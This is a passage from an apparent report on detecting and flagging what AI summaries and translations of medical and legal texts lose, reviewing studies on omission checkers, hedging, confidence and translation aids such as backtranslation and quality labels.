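Software should usually try to repair a loss before flagging it. If a checker detects that the summary of the hospital note lacks "unless your pulse falls below 50", the software can put the words back. It would make no sense to tell the patient instead that the summary may have omitted an exception. The software should then compare the repaired version with the source again, since a model's own list of its changes can be wrong, as ChatGPT's was for the earthquake instructions.

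Keeping a clause verbatim works well in an English summary of an English contract, where "express consent" is more exact than any paraphrase. It also works well for limits on what an AI agent may do. It doesn't help a patient who reads only Somali, except for details such as numbers and the drug name on the box.

Questions work best when they are about the reader's situation, because someone who has never seen the exception for pregnancy can still answer "Are you pregnant?" A system summarizing the Australian privacy rule could ask whether the company is subject to the Privacy Act before deciding which parts to keep. If the source is ambiguous, the system should ask the author instead, as a medical interpreter would.

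Asking one question at the start can take less time than reading ten flags at the end. Questions still take time, though, so the system has to weigh their benefits against that time, as it does with flags. Horvitz developed this approach in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) with LookOut, an email assistant that had to decide when to offer help with scheduling meetings.

Sending the text to a person makes sense for a Somali discharge note, given how often machine versions contained serious errors. It makes less sense for an earthquake warning that people need within a minute, and templates already translated by people are safer there. Human reviewers also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the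 planted errors. Reviewers will probably do better if a flag points them to the doubtful sentence, so flags that would only confuse a patient can go to the reviewer instead.

Flags suit possible losses that the software detects but can't confirm or repair, if the reader can act on them. They also suit deliberate omissions. For example, "This summary leaves out two exceptions to the liability limit" lets the reader decide whether to look them up.

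### What a model can know about its own losses

A model can often list what it deliberately left out. If it shortens a contract to a page, it can report that it skipped the clauses on notices and governing law, because the contract is still in its context window. The list is more likely to be right if the model selects what to skip before writing the summary. If it is asked for the list afterward, it has to compare the two texts and may overlook an omission.

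A model can distort a text without noticing. If it replaces "may be" with "is" because "is" seems the natural wording, it has made no decision that it could report later, and asking how confident it is won't necessarily help.

Research on models' confidence in their own answers shows how unreliable such reports can be. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared how decisive each statement sounds (D) with the model's confidence in it, estimated from repeated answers (C). Both run from 0 to 1, and the score for an answer is

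F = 1 − the average of |D − C| over its statements

The uncertainty that the 16 tested models expressed matched their confidence poorly, and asking them to express uncertainty helped only a little. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their confidence improved the scores by up to 61%. Training can also help. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* reports that training three small models on their own answers, with suitable hedges added, raised a related score from about 0.52 to as much as 0.79.

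A model might still use hedges in its own consistent way, with "perhaps" always meaning 90% confidence, for example. Software could then convert its hedges into probabilities. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the same hedge on other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on similar questions but 0.26 on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors (0.08 and 0.12), but its confidence was similar whichever hedge it used, so the hedges were little help in telling which answers to doubt.

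These studies measure confidence in answers to questions, and their method doesn't suit rewriting well. Liu and Cohan count how often repeated answers contradict each other. A model that writes "is" in one version and "may be" in the next has not contradicted itself, so this measure would miss the lost hedge. A translator that turns "must not" into "muss nicht" ("does not have to") every time would score as completely confident. Finding such errors requires comparing the output with the source.

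### A second comparison with the source

Models are better at noticing additions to a text than deletions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original and an edited version side by side and asked what was missing. The models did poorly even though the edits were simple deletions, and they found insertions in the same kind of material far more reliably. One likely reason is that a language model relates words to other words, and a deletion leaves no word to relate to. Current models may do better, but the benchmark didn't test subtler losses such as a missing reason.

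Fox and colleagues ran a more realistic test with clinical notes. They took notes that matched their consultations and removed, added or altered one fact. A model then scored the flawed and correct notes separately, without being told which was which. Across eight ways of asking, it gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, counting ties as half. When a fact had been removed, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

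Asking whether anything important was missing mostly made the model flag more notes, including correct ones. With yes-or-no answers, it flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the correct ones. Neither asking eight times and combining the answers nor using software to search for a better prompt solved the problem.

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. One model lists the important facts in the consultation without seeing the note. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity, and then the program checks whether the note contains each one. This method caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that told a model to follow much the same procedure, with plenty of room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

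Both methods still miss most omissions, but their flags are much more useful than those in the 4% example. If 15% of notes had an omission, about 62% of the first method's flags and about half of the second's would be correct. The first method also identifies the missing fact, so the software can suggest a fix.

The list needs careful pruning. A cruder version checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover all of them, so it flagged 98.7% of the correct notes. Unlike the fact list in Asgari and colleagues' study, this one is used only to check the note, not to write it.

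Neither method could reliably detect an omission when the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, an examination finding might be missing from its proper section but mentioned in the diagnosis. This is often harmless, but a doctor who checks only the usual section would miss the finding.

It may be wise to check for losses with a different model from the one that wrote the summary or translation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* cites research in which models gave inflated scores to text that resembled their own. But in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, a 2025 comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. These tests measured overall scores, and there seems to be no good test of whether a model can list the hedges, duties and exceptions that its own summary or translation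 lost.

For translations, the comparison should probably be made sentence by sentence. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of models that revise their draft literary translations, takes this approach because model judges tend to miss errors in long texts. It adds a word-overlap score, partly because the judges sometimes don't penalize omissions.

A hospital would still have to test any checker on its own documents. When Fox and colleagues tried their methods on 261 notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds they had set on the test notes carried over. After recalibration, the single prompt found more omissions than the best ordinary judge, with half as many false alarms.

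## Warnings in words and source wording kept in place

When software finds a possible loss that it can't repair, or leaves something out on purpose, how it flags this determines how much the reader learns and how much work is left to do.

### Five forms for one summary

The invented hospital note told a patient to keep taking some tablets until the clinic called, "unless your pulse falls below 50", and the summary dropped the exception. A flag in or beside that summary could take any of these forms:

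| Form | Example | What the patient learns | What the patient has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI wrote this summary. It may contain mistakes." | Nothing about this particular summary | Compare all of it with the note |
| Note on one passage | "Keep taking them until the clinic calls. (The doctor's note gives an exception. Ask the clinic.)" | This instruction has an exception | Find out what the exception is |
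| List of omissions | "Left out: when to stop the tablets early; the exact period for the 4-tablet limit." | Which subjects are missing | Look up the ones that matter |
| Verbatim quotation | "Keep taking them until the clinic calls, 'unless your pulse falls below 50'." | The exception itself | Check their pulse |
| Link to the source | "Keep taking them until the clinic calls. (See sentence 2 of the note.)" | Where the instruction comes from | Open the note and compare |

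*U-Lens* (2026), a study of long AI answers, treats dealing with uncertainty as a process of locating, evaluating and responding to it. The disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, but it isn't strictly a flag, and it leaves all three steps to the patient. The passage note and the link both locate the problem for the patient. With the quotation, the patient only has to respond.

A passage note is better suited to a doubt the software can't settle than to a known gap it can repair. For example, the software could add a note that "them" may mean either the new tablets or all the patient's tablets.

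A program can also check a quotation with an ordinary text search, so no model has to judge whether the meaning survived. But an exact quotation can still mislead if it stops too early. "Keep taking them until the clinic calls" matches the doctor's words exactly but leaves out the rest of the instruction. The software therefore has to copy the whole instruction, including its conditions.

### What translators do with a doubt

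A careful translator who meets an unclear phrase usually researches it or asks the client, and adds a note only if the doubt remains. Translators also put the original term in brackets when the target language has no good equivalent, as in "a notary (*notario público*)". This helps readers who know the term or can show it to someone who does. For example, a patient with a Somali translation could ask a pharmacist about a drug by pointing to its English name.

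An ambiguity the translator can't resolve needs a different kind of note. "Take the tablet with food if you feel sick" could mean that only people who feel sick should take the tablet, or that everyone should take it and people who feel sick should also eat. If the target language forces a choice, the translator can use one reading and give the other in a note.

Source wording kept in brackets should carry over to AI output easily, because the software only has to copy it. Notes about ambiguity should carry over fairly well too, because the ambiguity is in the source text. A bilingual nurse can check the note against it, and the model doesn't have to estimate its own confidence. Notes about the translator's own doubts are harder to imitate, since a model can mistranslate a verb without any sign of doubt. All of these notes need a label or brackets to separate them from the author's words,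 just as interpreters say "the interpreter" instead of "I" when they speak for themselves.

A model's warning does not carry the accountability of a human translator's. Biel argues that many legal systems still require certified human translations because a professional takes responsibility for them. When such a translator writes "meaning unclear", the reader knows that a qualified person looked into the phrase and would have to defend that judgment. A model might write the same words after comparing the two texts thoroughly or without comparing them at all.

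### Hedges on AI answers

The main experiments on warnings in words tested AI answers to questions, not summaries or translations. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All but one group saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

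| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges shifted both in the same direction, but those changes could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

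The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that only first-person hedges work. Within each group, the impersonal hedges had the clearer effect. They reduced agreement from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, while the drop for first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. Perhaps the first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

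Neither kind of hedge fully stopped people from following wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly from 43.6% to 52.0%, and an impersonal hedge raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%, but people with no AI got 64.7% of the same questions right. When the AI was right, hedges lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points in the first-person group and 12 in the impersonal group.

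How participants explained the hedges may be the most useful result for summaries and translations. In the impersonal group, 51.5% thought the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was hard, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. In the impersonal group, 7.4% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 20.7% in the first-person group. An impersonal hedge in a medical summary, such as "It is unclear whether the tablets caused this", would be even easier to misread because it looks like the doctor's opinion.

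In a translated letter, readers may attribute "I'm not sure" to the letter's writer, since "I" normally means that person. "The translation software is not sure about this word" makes the source of the doubt clear. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a system called ShapeBot, in which changing "I think" to "ShapeBot thinks" affected how much people relied on it, so a developer would have to test the wording. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance that draws on the experiment, suggests first-person hedges but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire.

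The experiment also gives a reason not to depend on links. Participants opened a link for about a third of the questions but reported using their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer. A patient might likewise take "See sentence 2 of the note" as evidence that somebody had already checked the sentence.

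### Matching the words to the doubt

Random hedges are useful for an experiment, but a real system should hedge when it is likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the wording matches the model's confidence. They showed 301 people answers from three older models, 40 per person, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

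With the models' usual explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. For the models' internal confidence, it was 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information the models had about their own reliability.

Other participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they gave higher ratings when the wording was more certain. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. These ratings were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing ratings, so nobody had used a system that matched its wording to its confidence.

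Although participants' ratings improved, their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed the same, probably because they had only their own knowledge and the AI's explanation to go on. Accuracy rose in Kim and colleagues' study, where participants could search the web. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a way to find a better one. For a summary, that usually means checking the source text or asking its author, since a web search can't show what a doctor told a particular patient.

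Similar phrases can also have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after various openings, including 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, so each may come from only about 25 judgments. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that readers will treat "pretty sure" and "quite sure" as synonyms.

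Models don't use such gradations consistently either. Liu and Cohan checked whether each model ranked its hedges in the same order of confidence across sets of questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation was 0.86, where 1 is an identical order, but it fell to 0.39 when they left out statements without a hedge. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Much of the apparent consistency therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A system with two states, flagged and unflagged, may be more dependable than one that distinguishes "possibly" from "probably".

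### Highlighted words and general disclaimers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran the closest test of a blanket disclaimer against marks on specific words. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group's advice had uncertain words highlighted, and a third group got the reasoning without the final answer.

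The researchers measured whether people followed the right advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly above the ratio for plain advice. The highlighting made people follow bad advice less often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often. Nothing improved the ratio for the jars, perhaps because people can recheck an argument when a disclaimer prompts them to, but can't count beans hidden in a photograph.

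This is a surprising but limited success for the disclaimer. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times in about ten minutes, whereas a nurse might read the same line under every discharge summary for a year. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it with longer use, as they do with other alarms.

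The highlighting may have failed because it measured the probability the model gave each word, not whether the translation was accurate. Bo and colleagues colored words red if that probability was below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. If the model split its probability about evenly between "tablets" and "pills", a harmless word would turn pink. If it gave the German "muss nicht" a high probability, a dangerous mistranslation would go unmarked. Highlighting also cannot mark words that the translation leaves out.

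Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found a worse result for highlighting. They had 192 people answer eight medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by uncertainty. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but accuracy was about 65% with or without it.

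The diagram discouraged checking but did not raise agreement. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. The reduced checking was not a benefit, however, because their accuracy was no higher. The three displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all of the differences in results.

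### Listing what a simplified text lost

A list of omissions can give the missing information itself, as well as its topic. Trienes and colleagues designed such a list for simplified medical abstracts that presents each loss as a question and an answer. For the hospital note, one entry could be "When should I stop taking the tablets early?" with the answer "If your pulse falls below 50."

The question has to make sense to someone who has read only the simplified text. "Does the pulse exception apply to me?" would not, because the patient doesn't yet know there is an exception. The answer also has to be as easy to read as the simplified text, or the list will bring back the problem simplification was meant to solve.

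The human annotators found 41.7% of the losses in the abstracts' methods sections and only 3.5% in the conclusions. Typical questions were how many patients were in each group or how the study controlled for bias. These details help a reader judge a trial, but most would not change what a patient does next. A list of losses for someone about to act should therefore start with the critical items rather than follow the order of the source text.

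Models were much better at answering the questions than at finding the losses. Trained annotators judged 94% of GPT-4's answers correct, though half contained unexplained jargon. Its questions fully covered only 28.1% of the losses people had marked and partly covered another 3.4%. A program that split the original into small facts and tested whether the simplified text entailed each one at least partly covered 42.9% of the losses. It did so by producing 16.5 questions per abstract, while people wrote 9.6.

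Some of these misses may be differences of opinion, since the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a loss. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so newer models may do better. Trienes and colleagues did not test the lists on readers, so it isn't known whether patients would open them or understand more from reading them.

### The case against flags

One objection to flags is that they shift responsibility from the provider to the reader. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected this, including one who thought the AI hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". The suspicion is reasonable when a hospital prints "check the original" on a translation for someone who can't read the original. Even professionals often don't check. Biel cites surveys in Greece and Canada in which lawyers were highly satisfied with free machine translation, although many edited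 the output little or not at all.

The best reply is to give the reader something feasible to do and leave the rest to the provider. "Call this number before you take the tablets" still asks something of the patient, but it also requires the hospital to answer the call. Removing the flag would leave the patient unaware of a possible error without making the hospital any more responsible for it.

Flags also lengthen a text that is meant to be short. The summary of the hospital note has 19 words, and the passage note in the table would add 9. Quoting the exception would add only 6, so restoring the missing words can take less space than warning about them. For a long contract, the software could show a few critical clauses in full and list the remaining omissions separately, with the list opening on request.

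Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, though they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those explanations mostly gave reasons to believe the answer, so a long warning might work differently, but the finding is still a reason to keep flags brief.

The most serious objection is that a flag on one sentence can make the others look safe. If a summary has a note beside the dose but none beside the follow-up date, a patient may assume somebody checked the date. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this directly, but their results are compatible with it. One person who saw the diagram said they hadn't checked because the AI seemed to have summarized "all key information".

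Kim and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of whether hedging some answers makes people trust the others too much. If it did, people in the hedged groups should have done worse on wrong answers without a hedge than people who never saw hedges did on wrong answers. People who never saw a hedge answered correctly on 33.0% of the questions that the AI got wrong. When a wrong answer had no hedge, the group shown first-person hedges got 43.6% right and the group shown impersonal hedges got 32.8% right, so there is no sign of the effect. But this was an exploratory analysis, and half of the answers in those groups had hedges. Readers might draw stronger conclusions from the absence of a flag if flags were rare and usually right.

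A provider can reduce the risk by stating what the software did and did not check, for example "Checked against the doctor's note: doses and dates. Not checked: everything else." This is more informative than leaving the other sentences unmarked, although a hurried reader may remember only the word "checked".

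## Checks shown beside a translation, and how readers use them

A doctor who writes discharge instructions in English usually can't read the software's Chinese translation, but still has to decide whether to give it to the patient. Software can help by showing a check beside the translation, such as a quality rating or a backtranslation (the Chinese translated back into English). Researchers have tested several such checks, mostly on the people who hand over a translation rather than those who have to act on it.

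### Scoring the decision to hand it over

A decision is correct if the person hands over a good translation or holds back a bad one, and accuracy is the share of correct decisions. Confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA) also takes account of how sure the person was, on a scale from 1 to 5:

CWA = [s₁ × c₁ ÷ 5 + … + s_N × c_N ÷ 5] ÷ N

Here N is the number of decisions, c is the person's confidence in each one, and s is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The result lies between −1 and 1.

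Suppose a doctor judges four translations. Three decisions are correct, with confidence 5, 3 and 2, and one is wrong, with confidence 4. Accuracy is 75%, and CWA is (1 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.8) ÷ 4, or 0.30. If the doctor had made the same mistake with confidence 1, accuracy would still be 75%, but CWA would be 0.45.

CWA penalizes confident mistakes, which makes sense because a doctor who feels unsure may ask a colleague. But the score can also rise when people become more confident without becoming more accurate. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.12 by always reporting a confidence of 3 and 0.20 by always reporting 5, so a higher CWA doesn't prove that decisions improved.

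### Physicians and Chinese discharge notes

Mehandru and colleagues used CWA to score 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians judged Google Translate's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from six real discharge notes. Bilingual physicians had rated 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate.

Each participant first judged all 28 sentences without help, then judged them again with one of two aids. Thirty participants saw a quality label, and 35 saw a backtranslation, also produced by Google Translate. The label marked the translation as consistent with the source, as keeping most of its meaning, or as keeping only some of it and missing significant parts. The researchers told all participants to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, so the written version was a reminder rather than the patient's only information.

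The average scores, with CWA multiplied by 100, were:

| Aid | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Quality label | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Backtranslation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The improvement was statistically significant with labels but not with backtranslation. The final gap of 11 points somewhat overstates the advantage of labels, because the label group started 3.3 points ahead. Seeing the same sentences a second time probably explains little of the label group's improvement, because the backtranslation group also saw them twice and barely improved.

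For the dangerous errors, the result was the opposite. These are the percentages of physicians who made the correct decision about some of the riskiest translations:

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | With label | With backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy drugs to resume, plus a third for one week | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 53% | 94% |
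| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Drinking enough fluids today | Moderate | 40% | 89% |

The labels explain much of this. Both high-risk translations had the middle label, for Chinese text that keeps most of the meaning. That label sounds reassuring even though the missing part could be the dose. The life-threatening translation had the lowest label, and most physicians held it back.

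### More refusals or better judgment

The backtranslation group caught far more dangerous errors than the label group, but its overall score barely changed from its baseline, probably because it also refused many good translations. Mehandru and colleagues found that it did better than the label group on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones, as we would expect if its members simply refused more often. A physician who refused all 28 translations would catch every dangerous error but be right only 46% of the time.

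A backtranslation can make a decent translation look bad. One sentence told patients that they had been in the hospital because they lost consciousness after getting an IV line. The backtranslation read, "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection," although the quality model had rated the translation as consistent with the source. The odd present tense may well come from the translation back into English, since Chinese verbs have no tense, but a physician who sees only the English can't tell which translation introduced it. After the experiment, the backtranslation group rated its confidence in using Google Translate at work as 1.6 out of 5.

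The labels may not have improved physicians' own judgment much either. Someone who handed over only the translations labeled "consistent" would have judged 19 of the 28 correctly. With a confidence of 3 each time, they would have scored 21, close to the group's 19.6. Physicians may therefore have done better mainly by following the labels, in which case they would also repeat the labels' mistakes.

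Refusing more translations can still be the right policy. If a bilingual nurse is on duty, a refusal adds only a few minutes, and that delay is worth it to catch a wrong antibiotic dose. But if nobody can check the Chinese, a refusal means the patient goes home with an English sheet. Refusals would also waste more effort in ordinary use than in this experiment, where the researchers had picked difficult sentences and nearly half the translations were inadequate as a result.

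### Four aids for a Spanish translation

*Should I Share this Translation?* by Ki and colleagues gives a clearer answer about backtranslation. The researchers recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and dropped one who failed the attention checks. Participants imagined that they wanted to pass on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbor. For each of 20 translations, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", first alone and then with one of four aids:

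- Error highlights colored suspect words in the Spanish by severity, using the scoring model xCOMET.
- An explanation by the language model Llama 3 described the quality of the translation in English, in one or two sentences.
- A backtranslation by Google Translate showed the Spanish in English again.
- A table listed two or three questions about the content, with one answer from the original and one from the backtranslation. Matching answers were orange, and different ones were blue.

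Half of the translations were good enough to share, according to bilingual annotators, and half were not. The researchers had planted the errors. These are the results before and after people saw the aid:

| Aid | All decisions correct | Good translations accepted | Bad translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% |
| Model explanation | 63.4% → 69.3% | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% |
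| Backtranslation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% |
| Question table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% |

Every aid except the highlights raised accuracy significantly. Ki and colleagues favor the question table, which had the highest final accuracy and CWA, but the group that used it was also the best before seeing it. Accuracy rose 11.3 percentage points from the group's starting point with backtranslation and 10.6 with the table, and the two did not differ significantly at the end. (Ki and colleagues report the backtranslation gain as 18.7%, which is relative to the starting accuracy.) A clinic that can't run a large language model for the tables would probably lose little by showing backtranslations instead.

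Because there were equal numbers of good and bad translations, people couldn't raise their accuracy just by rejecting more of everything. Backtranslation improved their judgment here, since they accepted more of the good translations and rejected more of the bad ones. The effect of the model's explanations was closer to a general rise in rejections, as people who read them rejected many more bad translations but also a few more good ones. Half of the good translations contained a trivial flaw, such as an unusual word order, which a model assessing quality may well have mentioned.

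Three differences between the studies may explain why backtranslation worked better here than with the physicians. Spanish is closer to English than Chinese is, so translating into Spanish and back probably added fewer oddities. Google Translate may also have improved between the two studies. Finally, Ki and colleagues kept only translations whose quality the annotators largely agreed on, which makes the task easier than judging a real discharge note.

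### Changing one's mind, and failing to

Ki and colleagues also counted how people responded to each aid. They define over-reliance as changing a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid, and under-reliance as sticking with a wrong decision despite it:

| Aid | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Model explanation | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 7.2% | 21.1% |
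| Question table | 7.8% | 15.3% |

These figures describe reliance on the aid, not on the translation. Over-reliance in the more usual sense, accepting a bad translation, was much more common. Even with an aid, people accepted 46% of the bad translations with highlights, 38% with backtranslation, 32% with explanations and 31% with tables.

Explanations led to the most over-reliance by the researchers' definition, perhaps because they included a verdict and not just material for comparison. One participant said why they liked them: "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." People rated explanations, backtranslations and tables as equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, although explanations raised accuracy only about half as much as the other two. A developer who chose an aid by asking users which one they liked could easily pick one that improves accuracy less.

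### Why colored words didn't help

The highlights were on the Spanish words, which the participants couldn't read. One complained that the software "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". A red word might be a harmless synonym or the opposite of the original, and participants couldn't tell which from the color. Two of the ten bad translations were missing content, which highlights can't mark. The highlights group also reported the most mental effort, 4.94 on a scale of 7, compared with about 4 for the other groups.

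One remedy is to highlight the English words that caused the trouble. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues had already tried this in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), with 52 English speakers who wrote requests for Czech and Estonian websites. Their software matched each suspect word in the translation to its English source and colored the English word red. The highlighting didn't help, but the model was poor at finding errors. For wrong words, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its warnings that were right, was between 0.14 and 0.37 out of 1. The idea might be worth trying again with a better model.

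Highlights can be more useful to people who can read the output language. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people English translations of spoken French. A "mental model" here is a person's understanding of when the system is likely to fail. Before a program tried to answer a question from each translation, the user could request a professional retranslation of any sentence. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each retranslated sentence. In a four-sentence passage, replacing one sentence left 9 points and replacing all four left none. Users lost 6 points if they missed an error that made the program answer incorrectly.

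| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French speech | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

The highlights group had the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people tended to order a new translation of anything highlighted. That may be acceptable for a drug dose, but it would be expensive for a hospital that pays a translator by the sentence. People with only basic French hardly learned to predict the system's failures over the 16 passages and tended to send more sentences for retranslation. Each aid had 15 users, only four or five of them beginners, so the differences could easily change in a larger study.

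### Rewording until the English looks right

Writers can use a backtranslation to revise their text, as well as to decide whether to accept the translation. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, people could edit their English and watch the translation change. One wrote "I teach my son English", and the software translated "English" as the Czech word for "Englishman". Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the problem.

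Backtranslation raised people's confidence in their final translations by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers did not rate those translations significantly higher. People who had only a backtranslation reported an average confidence of 4.15, compared with 2.84 for those who had only highlights, though the quality of their translations was nearly the same (4.24 and 4.13). In general, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

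The rewording helps explain why quality didn't rise. The researchers compared people's earlier drafts with their final versions. With backtranslation alone, the final translation matched the person's English 0.33 points better than the earlier one had. But the new English matched the message they were supposed to convey 0.24 points less well, which offset most of the gain.

Doctors could easily do the same. A doctor who sees that "unless your pulse falls below 50" is garbled in the backtranslation might simplify the sentence until the backtranslation reads well, and drop the exception in the process. The Chinese would then be a faithful translation of an incomplete instruction. Software that invites people to reword should therefore compare the result with their first version, not just the latest one.

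### Why bad translations still get through

In all four of Ki and colleagues' groups, people with the aid still accepted bad translations more often than they refused good ones. The two rates were almost equal with explanations (32% and 31%), but people with question tables accepted 31% of the bad translations and refused only 15% of the good ones. One cause is that people lean toward acceptance. Before seeing any aid, they accepted 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones, though they could not read either.

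The aids also make it easier to confirm a translation than to reject it. To reject one, the aid has to show a difference and the reader has to notice it. If an error doesn't appear in the backtranslation, or no question covers it, the reader sees two matching English texts and reasonably takes the match as a good sign.

People who don't know the source language may miss even visible clues that a translation is wrong. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read messages from a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the museum, along with an English translation, to work out where she had been. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters from many languages, which matched a photograph of a floor. The translation began "Write letters", which pointed to a wall of handwritten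 notes instead.

Visitors who knew no Spanish noticed neither misleading errors like this one nor clumsy English, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the changes of meaning. Only visitors with good Spanish reliably detected both, and only they chose the right picture as often when the translation was misleading as when it wasn't. Misleading translations prompted people to compare the two texts more, but the comparison didn't help those who didn't know enough Spanish.

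Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know Spanish over-rely on translations because they have no way to check them, not because they are sure the translations are right. This seems plausible, especially since people who knew less Spanish also reported less confidence in their choices. But participants had to choose one of two pictures and couldn't decline or ask for help, so following the translation was often the only sensible choice. A clinic can let people decline or ask for help.

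People don't always notice what a translation leaves out, even when the source is beside it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a source text beside its AI translation. Some saw an easy-to-read version by a language model, and others saw a revision that kept more of the source. People rated the revision higher for simple stories, but the ratings did not differ reliably for dense literary and philosophical prose, even though the revision kept more of that source too.

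A contract or consent form is probably closer to the dense prose. But participants rated only general quality, and a specific question such as "Is any condition missing?" might have produced better results. With a question table, the reader in effect gets several such questions.

### Asking the recipient

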